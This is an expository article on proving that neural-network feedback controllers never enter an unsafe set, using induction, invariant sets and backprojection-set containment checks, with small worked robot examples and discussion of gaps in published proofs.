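# Proving that a controlled system never enters an unsafe set: invariant sets and induction in the verification of learned controllers

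## Background: a learned controller in a feedback loop

A controller repeatedly reads the condition of a physical system and sends it the next command. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. Engineers now often train a neural network to do this, because a network can learn strategies that are hard to write by hand and still run fast enough for real-time use. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the controlled system will be safe. In safety verification, engineers try to prove from a mathematical model that the system never enters a condition its designers have ruled out, such as a collision. One way is to use induction, showing that no single step leads from a permitted condition to a forbidden one and therefore that no number of steps does.

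### A robot beside an obstacle

A robot drives at a steady pace alongside a row of parked cars and can shift sideways once a second. Whether it hits them depends only on the clearance x between robot and cars, in metres. Here x is the *state* of the system. In general, the state is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, headings) that, together with the commands, determines what happens next. The sideways shift u is the *control input*, and the *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. For the robot, the rule is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write the general rule as p(x, u), which in the linear case becomes Ax + Bu + c, with known matrices A and B and a known vector c.

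A small neural network computes the input:

u = 0.25 · ReLU(2 − x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x − 2)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies ReLU to each entry of the result. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives the output. The robot's network has one layer of two ReLU units, or neurons. The robot moves away by a quarter of the shortfall when the clearance is under 2 metres, and moves in by half of the excess when it is over 2 metres. The input space of any ReLU network likewise splits into regions with one linear formula on each. The number of regions is a problem because each neuron is either on or off, so a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns to consider.

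Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the *closed loop*, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f(x) is 0.75x + 0.5 below 2 metres and 0.5x + 1 at 2 metres and above. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from a given start. From 6 metres, the robot goes to 4, then 3, then 2.5, and closes in on 2. Real loops are also subject to noise. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) draw a loop in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* in which sensor noise disturbs the measurement that the network receives and process noise disturbs the motion that follows.

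The *unsafe set* C holds the states the system must never enter. For the robot, C is every state with x ≤ 0. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) use two cars on a straight line, where C contains every state in which the front car's position is no greater than the rear car's. They add that a rear car that always brakes is trivially safe, so the interesting controllers also keep up with the front car.

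### Tests and proofs

Simulating many trajectories can still miss rare collisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studies a set of networks that compress the very large lookup table of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Bak and Tran searched backward from the unsafe states, in which aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and established that the networks do let aircraft collide. They also ran random simulations. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million runs contained 0.07 collisions on average, so a single batch would most likely have shown none. In those simulated collisions, the aircraft receiving advisories flew at 343 feet per second at most, while the backward search found a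 collision at 964 feet per second.

A proof covers every starting state in a given set, even though there are infinitely many. *Bounded-time safety* means that x(t) stays outside C for t = 0, 1, …, T, with some fixed horizon T, while *unbounded-time safety* means that it stays outside C for every t. Bacci and colleagues define safety in the unbounded sense because reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually does so in episodes of limited length, and only an unbounded proof shows that the learned strategy still works after an episode would have ended. The running example in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) is a car in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is off by at most 0.25, the car never leaves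 the road.

Most automatic tools for verifying closed loops cover only a finite number of steps, called the horizon. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six of these tools on 12 standard problems with horizons between 10 and 50 steps. All six failed to produce a result on one problem, a quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state and a 50-step horizon. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, attributes the limited horizon to approximation errors that compound from one step to the next.

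A longer horizon does not remove the gap between the two kinds of proof. Suppose a faulty network outputs u = −0.05 whatever the clearance, so that the robot moves 5 centimetres closer to the cars each second. If it starts 1.02 metres away, it is 2 centimetres away after 20 steps, so a 20-step safety proof for that start succeeds, but the robot hits a car at step 21. An attempted 21-step proof would have failed and revealed the fault, but a network with a slower drift could pass that check too.

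Ordinary mathematical induction closes the gap. To prove a statement for every t = 0, 1, 2, …, one proves it for t = 0 (the base case) and proves that whenever it holds at t it also holds at t + 1 (the inductive step). For the robot:

- The base case is that the robot starts outside C.
- The inductive step is that f takes every state outside C to another state outside C, and because f is the same at every time, checking one application of f is enough.
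- The robot is then outside C at time 1, hence at time 2, and so on without end.

The sound network passes the check because the next clearance is above 0.5 if x lies between 0 and 2, and at least 2 if x is 2 or more. The states outside C therefore form a positively invariant set, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. The faulty network fails because a robot 3 centimetres from the cars is outside C but its next state is inside C. The check requires no simulation to show this.

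### Which errors a safety proof can tolerate

One can write f out by hand for a network of two neurons. With hundreds, computing exactly which states the system can reach, or which lead to a collision, is generally intractable. Tools instead approximate these sets with simpler shapes, often boxes. An *over-approximation* contains the whole set and possibly other states. An *under-approximation* contains only states in the set, but may miss some.

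A safety proof can count too many states as reachable or dangerous, but it must not miss any. If an over-approximation of the reachable states does not intersect C, neither do the true reachable states, so Everett and colleagues need only outer bounds. The same holds when working backward. Rober and colleagues compute backprojection sets, the states that the controller drives into a target in one step, and they reject under-approximations for safety because an omitted state might lead to the obstacle. Under-approximations are useful for showing that a robot *will* reach a goal, since every state in the computed set must then lead there.

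Over-approximation can cause false alarms. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that moves in a plane and passes above or below an obstacle, depending on exactly where it starts. A method that encloses the robot's possible positions in a single convex shape (one without dents or holes) must stretch that shape across both routes, so it also covers the obstacle between them. The check then fails even though no trajectory collides. Akinwande and colleagues label such an outcome "inconclusive" because it does not imply that the system is unsafe.

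### What a network verifier does

A *network verifier* is a program that proves bounds on a neural network's outputs for every input in a region. Work in this area often uses two standard kinds of optimisation problem. A *linear program* is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and solvers handle even large ones quickly. A *mixed-integer linear program*, or MILP, also has variables restricted to integer values, usually 0 or 1. MILPs can express far more problems, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of integer variables.

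A MILP can represent a ReLU neuron exactly. Let a be the number going into the neuron, z the number coming out, s a switch that is 0 or 1, and M a constant larger than any value the neuron can take. Bacci and colleagues use constraints equivalent to these:

0 ≤ z − a ≤ M·s  and  0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − s)

Setting s = 0 forces z = a with a ≥ 0, and setting s = 1 forces z = 0 with a ≤ 0, which are the two branches of ReLU. Each neuron needs its own switch, so exact encodings scale poorly to large networks.

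The cheaper route replaces each neuron with straight lines above and below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain it for α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers. If a lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, then ReLU(a) is never below a, and never above the line h(a − l)/(h − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. For the robot with clearances from 0 to 6 metres, this gives ReLU(2 − x) ≥ 2 − x and ReLU(x − 2) ≤ (2/3)x. Substituting both into the closed loop yields

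f(x) ≥ x + 0.25(2 − x) − (1/3)x = 0.5 + (5/12)x

so the next clearance is at least half a metre from anywhere in the region. That is the inductive step, obtained without looking at the two cases separately. (The next clearance is also never more than 4 metres, so the robot does not slip out of the region on the far side, where the bound would no longer apply.)

If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier cuts the region into pieces, on which the lines fit more closely, and tries again on each. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. A run ends when the verifier proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time, which leaves the question open.

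Verifiers of this kind are now standard enough to be compared in a competition. In the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers run every tool on the same hardware and use common file formats for the networks and the properties to prove.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

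Much of this work concerns whether the network's output meets some condition for all inputs in a region, which is an *input-output property* of the network alone. The robot's network has the reassuring property that its command points away from the cars whenever the clearance is below 2 metres. This property would still hold if the same network controlled a robot whose wheels respond four times as strongly, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + 4u(t). But at a clearance of 6 metres the network outputs −2, so a robot starting there would move 8 metres towards the cars and crash on its first step.

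The same gap appears in ACAS Xu, a full-size system. Researchers have put a lot of work into input-output properties of its 45 networks, such as the property that the system commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead analysed the closed loop, under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisories turned it back into that path. An input-output property covers a single evaluation of the network, so it leaves out the aircraft's response and the network's command a second later.

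In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish *step-wise* verification, which examines a single decision of the controller without the environment, from *multi-step* verification, which examines trajectories of the controller and environment together. Step-wise methods are much more mature. In the survey's comparison table, only one method with formal rather than probabilistic guarantees is multi-step, and it relies on Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory for proving stability. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate safety as errors build up over a long run. They say multi-step methods lack standard benchmarks, which seems a little harsh given the suite that Akinwande and colleagues used, though that suite is small and its horizons are short.

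The survey uses "multi-step" for both finite and infinite horizons, so the label does not distinguish guarantees that hold for a limited time from those that hold indefinitely. Proof by induction also does not fit neatly into the survey's classification. It requires checking only one step, which is within reach of the mature tools, but the check must cover the closed loop, including the dynamics, and the conclusion holds for trajectories of any length.

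## Which states lead into the unsafe set

The inductive step fails if even one state outside C has its next state inside C. One way to look for such states is to start from C and collect every state that the closed loop sends there in one step. The result is the *backprojection set*, which mathematicians call the preimage of C under f:

P(C) = {x : f(x) ∈ C}

For the robot beside the parked cars, f(x) = 0.75x + 0.5 at clearances under 2 metres, so f(x) ≤ 0 when x ≤ −2/3. A negative clearance means the robot overlaps a car. A real car would prevent this, but the model allows it, and the analysis has to include some of these states because C consists of them. Let the *operating domain* X, the region of states that the analysis covers, run from −2 to 6 metres. Then P(C) runs from −2 to −2/3 metres and lies entirely in C.

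### Backprojection and backreachable sets

Computing P(C) exactly is intractable for a network of realistic size, so Rober and colleagues work with sets that are easier to compute. The *backreachable set* ignores the network and uses only the set U of control inputs that the hardware allows:

R(C) = {x ∈ X : p(x, u) ∈ C for some u ∈ U}

Suppose the robot can shift at most 2 metres towards the cars and 1 metre away from them in a second. The backreachable set R(C) then runs from −2 to 2, because at any clearance up to 2 metres some permitted shift hits a car. The faulty network that creeps 5 centimetres closer every second has the same backreachable set as the sound one. Everett and colleagues recommend using this set when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet.

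To take the network into account, write π(x) for its command in state x. A network verifier supplies a lower bound π_L(x) and an upper bound π_U(x) on that command. For linear dynamics, Rober and colleagues define an over-approximation P̄(C) and an under-approximation P̲(C), which differ in a single word:

P̄(C) = {x : Ax + Bu + c ∈ C for *some* u between π_L(x) and π_U(x)}

P̲(C) = {x : Ax + Bu + c ∈ C for *every* u between π_L(x) and π_U(x)}

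The network's actual command always lies between the bounds. If every command in that range leads into C, the actual one does too, and if the actual one leads into C, then some command in the range does. Hence P̲(C) ⊆ P(C) ⊆ P̄(C).

For the robot, straight-line bounds over the whole domain put ReLU(2 − x) between 2 − x and 3 − x/2, and ReLU(x − 2) between 0 and 1 + x/2. Substituting these into the network gives

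−0.5x ≤ π(x) ≤ 0.75 − 0.125x

so the next clearance lies between 0.5x and 0.75 + 0.875x. The lower end is in C when x ≤ 0, and the whole range is in C when x ≤ −6/7.

| Set | What leads into C from its states | Clearances in metres |
|---|---|---|
| P̲(C) | every command within the verifier's bounds | −2 to −6/7 |
| P(C) | the network's actual command | −2 to −2/3 |
| P̄(C) | some command within the verifier's bounds | −2 to 0 |
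| R(C) | some command the hardware allows | −2 to 2 |

At x = −0.5, for example, the network moves the robot out to 0.125 metres, but the bounds are too loose to confirm this, so P̄(C) includes the state anyway.

Every state in P(C) also lies in the backreachable set R(C), so the verifier only has to bound the network on R(C). This is the main use of the backreachable set, because the bounds are tighter on a smaller region. For the robot, the first neuron is on and the second is off throughout R(C), so the straight-line bounds match the network exactly, and P̲(C) and P̄(C) both equal P(C).

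With nonlinear dynamics, R(C) is also too hard to compute exactly. Rober and colleagues replace the dynamics with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which allow several possible next states for each state and input. R̄(C) contains the states from which some allowed input has a possible next state in C, so P(C) ⊆ R(C) ⊆ R̄(C).

The inclusion P(C) ⊆ R(C) is guaranteed only if the network's commands stay within the limits in U. If an engineer declares a limit of 1 metre towards the cars but the network can command 2, a robot 1.5 metres from the cars could crash even though it is outside the computed R(C). Wide limits avoid this mistake but make the region large and the bounds loose.

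### What an under-approximation can find

The faulty network's backprojection set runs from −2 to 0.05 metres. If a tool returns an under-approximation that runs from −2 to 0.03, it has proved that a robot with a clearance of 2 centimetres will crash within a second, because that state is in the set and outside C. Another tool might return the states from −2 to −0.1. This under-approximation is also correct and contains no state outside C, but a robot at 4 centimetres still crashes. Even the empty set is a correct under-approximation of P(C), so an under-approximation that contains no state outside C is not evidence of safety.

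Sampled states that enter C give a simple under-approximation of the states that lead into it, and Rober and colleagues used them to expose a flaw in one of their own controllers. A network chose the speed and heading of a robot in the plane, with an obstacle at the origin and the starting region to its left. Over nine steps, the over-approximated backprojection sets stayed clear of the starting region, which proved the robot safe for that horizon. Oddly, successive sets moved farther to the right of the obstacle. Rober and colleagues simulated sampled states there for one step and confirmed that some robots on that side drive left into the obstacle.

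The cause was how the training data represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π, and both ends point right, away from the obstacle. The desired heading was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it must pass through π, which points left, somewhere between the two. If the headings had run from −π to π, the flaw would have appeared on the left of the obstacle, and the backprojection sets would have reached the starting region.

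### Where the term comes from

Backprojections come from research on robot assembly. Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, considers a robot that must put a peg into a hole although its position sensors may not distinguish one side of the hole from the other. A known trick is to start the peg slightly left of the hole and command a motion down and to the right, so that the peg lands on the surface beside the hole and slides in.

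Lozano-Perez, Mason and Taylor (1984), in *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, gave a formal method for deriving these strategies from the geometry of the parts and estimates of the errors. As Erdmann describes it, the planner computes the *pre-image* of the goal, which is the set of positions from which a commanded motion is certain to reach the goal and the robot is certain to recognise that it has arrived. The planner then treats the pre-image as a new goal and repeats the process until a pre-image contains the robot's starting position. Erdmann showed that pre-images are uncomputable in general. He gave an algorithm for computing his backprojections, which don't require the robot to recognise that it has arrived.

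Everett and colleagues applied the term "backprojection" to neural-network controllers, "with slightly different definitions". In Erdmann's setting, the planner chooses a command and works out where the robot should start. With a trained network, the planner has no command to choose because the network determines it from the current state. The backprojection set therefore describes what that particular controller will do.

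The fixed network also makes the backward computation harder. Erdmann's robot moves through free space in straight lines, which are easy to trace back. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 does not determine the input, and a network's weight matrices often have no inverse either. A network that outputs ReLU(2 − x) − ReLU(x − 2), which equals 2 − x, moves the robot beside the cars to 2 metres from any position, so knowing that the robot is now at 2 metres gives no information about where it was before. Rober and colleagues avoid inverting the network by running a verifier forward over the backreachable set and then solving for the states that could lead into C.

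### States that may enter and states that must

So far each state has had one successor. With disturbances such as wind or wheel slip, it has a set of possible successors, next(x). Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore define two kinds of predecessor for a set S. In one step, they are:

prev_A(S) = {x : next(x) ∩ S ≠ ∅}  (states that *may* enter S)

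prev_G(S) = {x : next(x) ⊆ S}  (states that *must* enter S)

The subscripts correspond to "allowable" and "guaranteed". Without disturbances, both sets equal the backprojection set P(S). (Akinwande and colleagues call both of them backward reachable sets, although both depend on the particular network. Their method does not need limits on the control input, so they have no use for a separate set that ignores the network.)

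Suppose the robot's wheels can slip by up to 0.25 metres either way each second. With the sound network, the robot may enter C from x ≤ −1/3, depending on the slip, and must enter C from x ≤ −1, whatever the slip. With the faulty network, it may enter C from x ≤ 0.3 and must enter C only from x ≤ −0.2. A safety check that considered only the states from which the robot must enter C would miss the fault, because under the faulty network those states are all in C already, yet a robot 10 centimetres from the cars can hit one if its wheels slip towards them.

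An avoidance proof therefore needs an over-approximation of prev_A(C). If no starting state is in it, no starting state can enter C in the next step, whatever the disturbance. For a longer horizon, the proof needs an over-approximation of the states that can enter C in each number of steps up to the horizon, and no starting state may be in any of these sets.

To prove that the robot reaches a goal, we need the states from which it must arrive, whereas a safety proof uses the states from which it may enter the unsafe set. Suppose the goal is a clearance between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. With the sound network and the same slip, the robot may reach the goal in one step from any clearance between 1 and 3.5 metres, but it is certain to do so only from clearances between 5/3 and 2.5 metres. From 3 metres, it heads for 2.5, and an outward slip makes it miss. Every starting state must lie in an under-approximation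 of prev_G of the goal, rather than the over-approximation used for safety, because an over-approximation could include states from which the robot misses.

In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) prove that under-approximations are sound for showing that a system without disturbances reaches a goal over several steps. They require the starting states to lie in the union of the sets for 1, 2, …, k steps, so different starting states may reach the goal at different times. The backward condition of Akinwande and colleagues is stricter because it requires a single number of steps that works for every starting state. Forward analysis needs only over-approximations, for both goals and safety. If an over-approximation of the states reached at some time lies inside the goal, the robot reaches the goal.

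The same distinction appears in robot planning, where LaValle's *Backprojections* (2020) calls the two sets the weak and strong backprojections. In its example, states are whole numbers, a command adds 2, and nature then adds −1, 0 or 1. The weak backprojection of the goal {−1, 0, 1} is {−4, −3, −2, −1, 0}, and the strong one is {−2}. LaValle points out that the weak backprojection of a set is the union of those of its individual points, but the strong one is not. For example, no state is certain to reach 0, yet −2 is certain to reach the goal. One can therefore split an unsafe set into pieces and separately find the states that may enter each piece, but splitting a goal this way can miss states that are certain to reach it.

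### Working backward or forward

If the sets were computed exactly, forward and backward analysis would give the same answer. A trajectory leads from the starting set to C in t steps exactly when the set of states reachable in t steps intersects C, or equivalently, when the starting set intersects the t-step backprojection set. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell (2006) similarly concludes that any of the forward or backward sets can be used for safety analysis of systems whose inputs are treated as worst-case, but adds that backward constructions are more prone to numerical trouble. The case for working backward with neural networks therefore depends on how the approximations behave.

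Rober and colleagues tested this on their robot that passes above or below an obstacle, using a network that sets its horizontal and vertical velocity. The obstacle is a square 2 units wide, centred at the origin, and the robot starts in a smaller square to its left. When the starting square was centred at (−5, 1), every trajectory passed above the obstacle and forward analysis proved safety. They then centred it at (−5, 0), so that some trajectories went above and others below. The convex forward sets stretched across both routes and covered the obstacle, so forward analysis raised a false alarm after 0.5 seconds of computing. Backward analysis took 2 seconds and proved safety, because the over-approximated backprojection sets stayed close to the obstacle and never reached the starting square. When the researchers trained a network to drive into the obstacle from some states, the sets reached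 the starting square and the analysis correctly failed to prove safety.

One obvious way to repair forward analysis is to cut the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately. Together, the pieces' reachable sets form a non-convex set, which can leave a gap for the obstacle. Everett and colleagues tested this on a simple system with a position and a velocity. Cutting the starting set into 16 pieces reduced their error measure from 1,590 to 34 and increased the computing time from 0.017 to 0.263 seconds. Without splitting, an earlier method was more precise, with an error of 207, but took over 42 seconds.

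Rober and colleagues object that the cut in their example would have to follow the network's learned decision boundary perfectly, which would be hard in practice. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed horizon. The network is continuous, so robots that start close enough together stay close for any fixed number of steps, and a small enough piece cannot spread around both sides of the obstacle in that time. But the pieces may have to be tiny, because the velocity field that the network imitates jumps at the horizontal axis. At the centre of the starting square, the vertical velocity switches from about −0.47 just below the axis to 0.47 just above it, and the network can only smooth this into a steep slope. If the distance between neighbouring robots doubles with every step, each extra step halves the maximum width of a piece.

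Backward analysis has a corresponding weakness when trajectories from different directions run into the same obstacle. The states that lead there form separate groups, and a single box around them also covers safe states in between. The unsafe set also contains no information about which earlier states are realistic. If the state includes velocity, the backprojection set can extend far in position because it includes unrealistically fast vehicles. Rober and colleagues rely on the operating domain to exclude them.

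A backward step also usually takes more computation than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues combine the two. For a 50-step problem with a simplified car, they computed 47 steps forward from the start and 3 backward from the unsafe set. The car is safe if none of the forward sets overlaps the unsafe set and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets.

Backward analysis can also finish early. Rober, Everett and How (2022) note in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* that if a controller always avoids the obstacle, the true backprojection set is empty and the computation can stop, whereas forward analysis has to continue to the end of the horizon. For the robot beside the cars, P(C) is not empty, because a robot deep inside a car is still inside it a second later. But even the loose over-approximation P̄(C), which runs from −2 to 0, lies entirely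 within C. This containment condition, P̄(C) ⊆ C, also allows the computation to stop after one step.

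## The containment proof, premise by premise

The computation can stop after one step because the containment condition is the inductive step in another form. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, state this as a lemma about two moving agents, where C is the set of relative positions at which the agents collide. For a closed loop in general, the lemma is:

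If P̄(C) ⊆ C and x(t) ∉ C, then x(t+τ) ∉ C for every τ ≥ 0.

### The induction, line by line

The base case is that the system starts outside C. For the inductive step, suppose that x(k) is outside C at some time k. Then:

1. x(k) ∉ P̄(C), because P̄(C) lies within C.
2. x(k) ∉ P(C), because P̄(C) is an over-approximation and so contains every state in P(C).
3. f(x(k)) ∉ C, because P(C) contains every state that f sends into C.
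4. x(k+1) ∉ C, because the system moves from x(k) to f(x(k)), as it does at every other time.

The argument doesn't depend on the neural network or the form of the dynamics. These only affect how hard it is to compute P̄(C).

Rober and colleagues had already proved a similar result by reasoning about sets instead of a trajectory. If A ⊆ B, then P(A) ⊆ P(B), because any state that leads into A also leads into B. Applying this to P(C) ⊆ C gives P(P(C)) ⊆ P(C) ⊆ C. The same step can be repeated any number of times, so every state that ever leads into C is already in C. They applied this result to a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. The first over-approximated set lay inside the obstacle set, so a six-step proof did not need the other five sets.

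The set C, which Rober and colleagues conclude is "an invariant set", is invariant only backward in time. Going forward, no trajectory leaves the complement of C, but a trajectory may leave C itself, as the robot beside the cars does when the network moves it from −0.5 to 0.125 metres.

### What a failed check means

When P(C) is exact, the condition P(C) ⊆ C is also necessary for every state outside C to be safe forever. If the condition fails, some state x is in P(C) but not in C, and a system that starts at x enters C after one step.

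This equivalence covers *every* state outside C, including those where the system would never start. For example, the robot with the badly represented headings fails the exact condition even though it is safe for nine steps from its starting region. A failure therefore proves that a dangerous state exists, but not that the system can reach it from its actual starting states.

With an over-approximation, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The check can fail only because the bounds are loose, so a failure does not settle whether the system is safe. An engineer can then simulate one step from states that are in P̄(C) but outside C. If one of them enters C, it is a counterexample to the claim that all states outside C are safe. If none does, the question remains open, and the engineer can repeat the check with tighter bounds.

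### A network that creeps toward the obstacle

A one-dimensional example shows both outcomes. Let an obstacle occupy C = [−1, 1], and let the closed loop be

x(t+1) = x − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(−x − 1)

Each ReLU is on in only one region, so there are three cases:

- If x > 1, the next state is (x + 1)/2, which is greater than 1.
- If x < −1, the next state is (x − 1)/2, which is less than −1.
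- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the state does not change.

The states that lead into C are therefore those already in C, so P(C) = C and the condition holds. From x = 3, the system moves to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, halving its distance from the obstacle at each step. After 20 steps the gap is about 2 millionths of a unit. A simulation would show the system getting ever closer and give no reason to expect it to stay out of the obstacle, but the induction proves that it never enters.

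Suppose a verifier uses straight-line bounds on the domain from −5 to 5. The upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is 0.4x + 2, and the one for ReLU(−x − 1) is 2 − 0.4x. With zero as the lower bound for both, the next state lies between 0.8x − 1 and 0.8x + 1. That range meets C whenever x is between −2.5 and 2.5, so P̄(C) = [−2.5, 2.5] and the check fails, although the system is safe.

Recomputing the bounds on P̄(C), which is smaller than the original domain, tightens the result. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) repeat this step in *DRIP* and show that every round gives a valid over-approximation. Here the upper end of the set falls from 2.5 to about 1.62 and then 1.28. It approaches 1 without reaching it, because the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) stays above zero at x = 1 as long as the region has 1 in its interior, so the check fails after any number of rounds. If the verifier cuts the domain at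 −1 and 1, each neuron is either on or off throughout each piece, so the bounds are exact and the check passes immediately. Cuts in other places fail however fine they are, because some piece still has 1 in its interior.

This example is extreme because states just outside the obstacle stay just outside it, which leaves no margin for error in the bounds. Systems with more margin can still need many pieces. For the quadrotor, Rober and colleagues had to divide the range of each of the six state variables into five, giving 15,625 pieces. A coarser uniform division failed to verify the system, even though it was safe. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar effect for a barrier function, a function of the state whose level set separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. For a traffic model with only two state variables, a one-step condition needed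 103,000 boxes, while a version covering up to 100 steps needed four.

### When the state leaves the operating domain

Line 2 of the proof requires P̄(C) to contain every state that leads into C. But Dong and colleagues compute P̄(C) by searching only inside the operating domain X, so the computed set is guaranteed to include P(C) only within X. Their proof therefore assumes at each step k that the state is both in X and outside C, but it shows only that the next state is outside C. The next induction step also needs that state to be in X, so the published proof assumes rather than derives that the system stays in its domain.

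The assumption can fail. Let X = [−10, 10] and C = (−1, 1), and let the closed loop be

f(x) = 2x − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) − 12·ReLU(x − 10)

Inside the domain, every state outside C moves one unit away from 0, so 5 goes to 6 and −5 goes to −6. The only states in X that lead into C are those between −0.5 and 0.5, which are already in C, so the containment check passes. But a system that starts at 9 goes to 10, then to 11, and then to f(11) = 22 − 10 − 12 = 0, in the middle of the obstacle. The full set P(C) also includes the states from about 10.91 to 11.09, which the search did not cover.

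The collision comes from a single neuron that is off throughout the domain and switches on just beyond it. Something similar could easily happen in a trained network, because training on states between −10 and 10 only weakly constrains its output at 11.

One repair is to count leaving the domain as unsafe. The check then becomes:

for every x in X but outside C, f(x) is also in X and outside C.

The induction must now show that if both facts hold at one step, they also hold at the next. In the example, the new check fails because 9.5 goes to 10.5. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) sets up the problem this way for systems in continuous time. Its safe set is a bounded region of admissible states with the obstacles removed, and the aim is to prove that no trajectory leaves it, whether by hitting an obstacle or by crossing the outer edge.

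Another repair is to keep the original check and separately prove that the whole domain X is positively invariant. A network verifier can prove this with one forward step. The robot beside the cars passes, since f maps clearances between −2 and 6 metres to clearances between −1 and 4 metres. So does the creeping network, which maps [−5, 5] to [−3, 3]. This repair requires slightly more than the first, because states inside C must also stay in the domain.

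Both repairs reject some safe systems. If we delete the last neuron from the example, the system moves away from the obstacle forever, which is safe, but it eventually leaves any bounded domain. The backreachable set helps in such cases. In their first paper on backprojection sets, Rober and colleagues define this set using only the control limits, with no operating domain. If the system without the last neuron can move at most one unit per step, its backreachable set is (−2, 2). No state outside this interval can enter C in one step, so checking the network on (−2, 2) covers the whole line. As before, the network has to respect the declared limit. The original network does not, since it commands a move of −11 units at x = 11. The method is also less useful when the backreachable set is unbounded, as can happen when C restricts position but not speed.

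One can also build the assumption into the model. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the dynamics as a function that always returns a state in the same state space, so the model cannot leave it. Rober and colleagues clip the next state to the domain for nonlinear systems, and assume for both linear and nonlinear systems that the domain contains all possible previous states. Clipping is reasonable for a speed that a motor cannot exceed, but for a position it is right only if something physically stops the vehicle. In the example, clipping would hold the system at 10 for ever, and the model would be safe, but a real vehicle with no wall at 10 would continue to 11.

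### The same gap in stability proofs

Researchers who prove that a controller brings a system to a target state face the same gap. They look for a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. A verifier checks the decrease within a bounded region, and the researchers then certify the states in that region where V is below some threshold. V falls in the next step from any of these states, but in discrete time that step can take the system outside the region, where the verifier hasn't checked that V keeps falling.

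Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, criticise earlier methods for certifying sets that are "not guaranteed to be invariant". They add the condition that the next state must lie in the verified region. One of the methods they criticise comes from Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*. The criticism of that method seems misplaced on this point, because Wu and colleagues' definition of a certified set already requires every next state to lie in the verified region.

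In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use V itself to show that the next state stays in the verified region X. They surround X with a ring wide enough that no single step from X can jump over it, and compute c*, the lowest value of V on the ring. They then certify only the states in X where V is below some c smaller than c*. V decreases at the next step from any such state, so it remains below c*. The next state therefore cannot be on the ring, and it cannot be beyond the ring, so it must be in X.

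This argument can also support a collision proof. If all the starting states lie in a set certified this way, the system never leaves X, so a containment check on X is enough to prove that the system never enters C.

### The same dynamics and the same obstacles

Line 4 uses the same f at every time. Dong and colleagues make this explicit by treating the time step in their computation as arbitrary, so one computed set applies to all steps. If an operator replaces the sound network on the parked-car robot with the faulty one, the check on the sound network doesn't cover the steps after the swap. When a system switches among several controllers, each needs its own check against the same C. If all of them pass, the induction works for any order of switching, because every step that starts outside C also ends outside C. If a controller has an internal memory or follows a timetable, the memory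 or the clock must be included in the state.

The unsafe set must also stay the same. Lv and colleagues consider obstacles that appear after a system has gone into service, which the network never met in training and may drive into. Suppose a new obstacle D appears beside C. A state leads into the union of the two exactly when it leads into one of them, so

P(C ∪ D) = P(C) ∪ P(D)

The old proof shows that P(C) lies in C, so the engineer only has to check that P(D) lies in C ∪ D. This check requires computing one new backprojection set.

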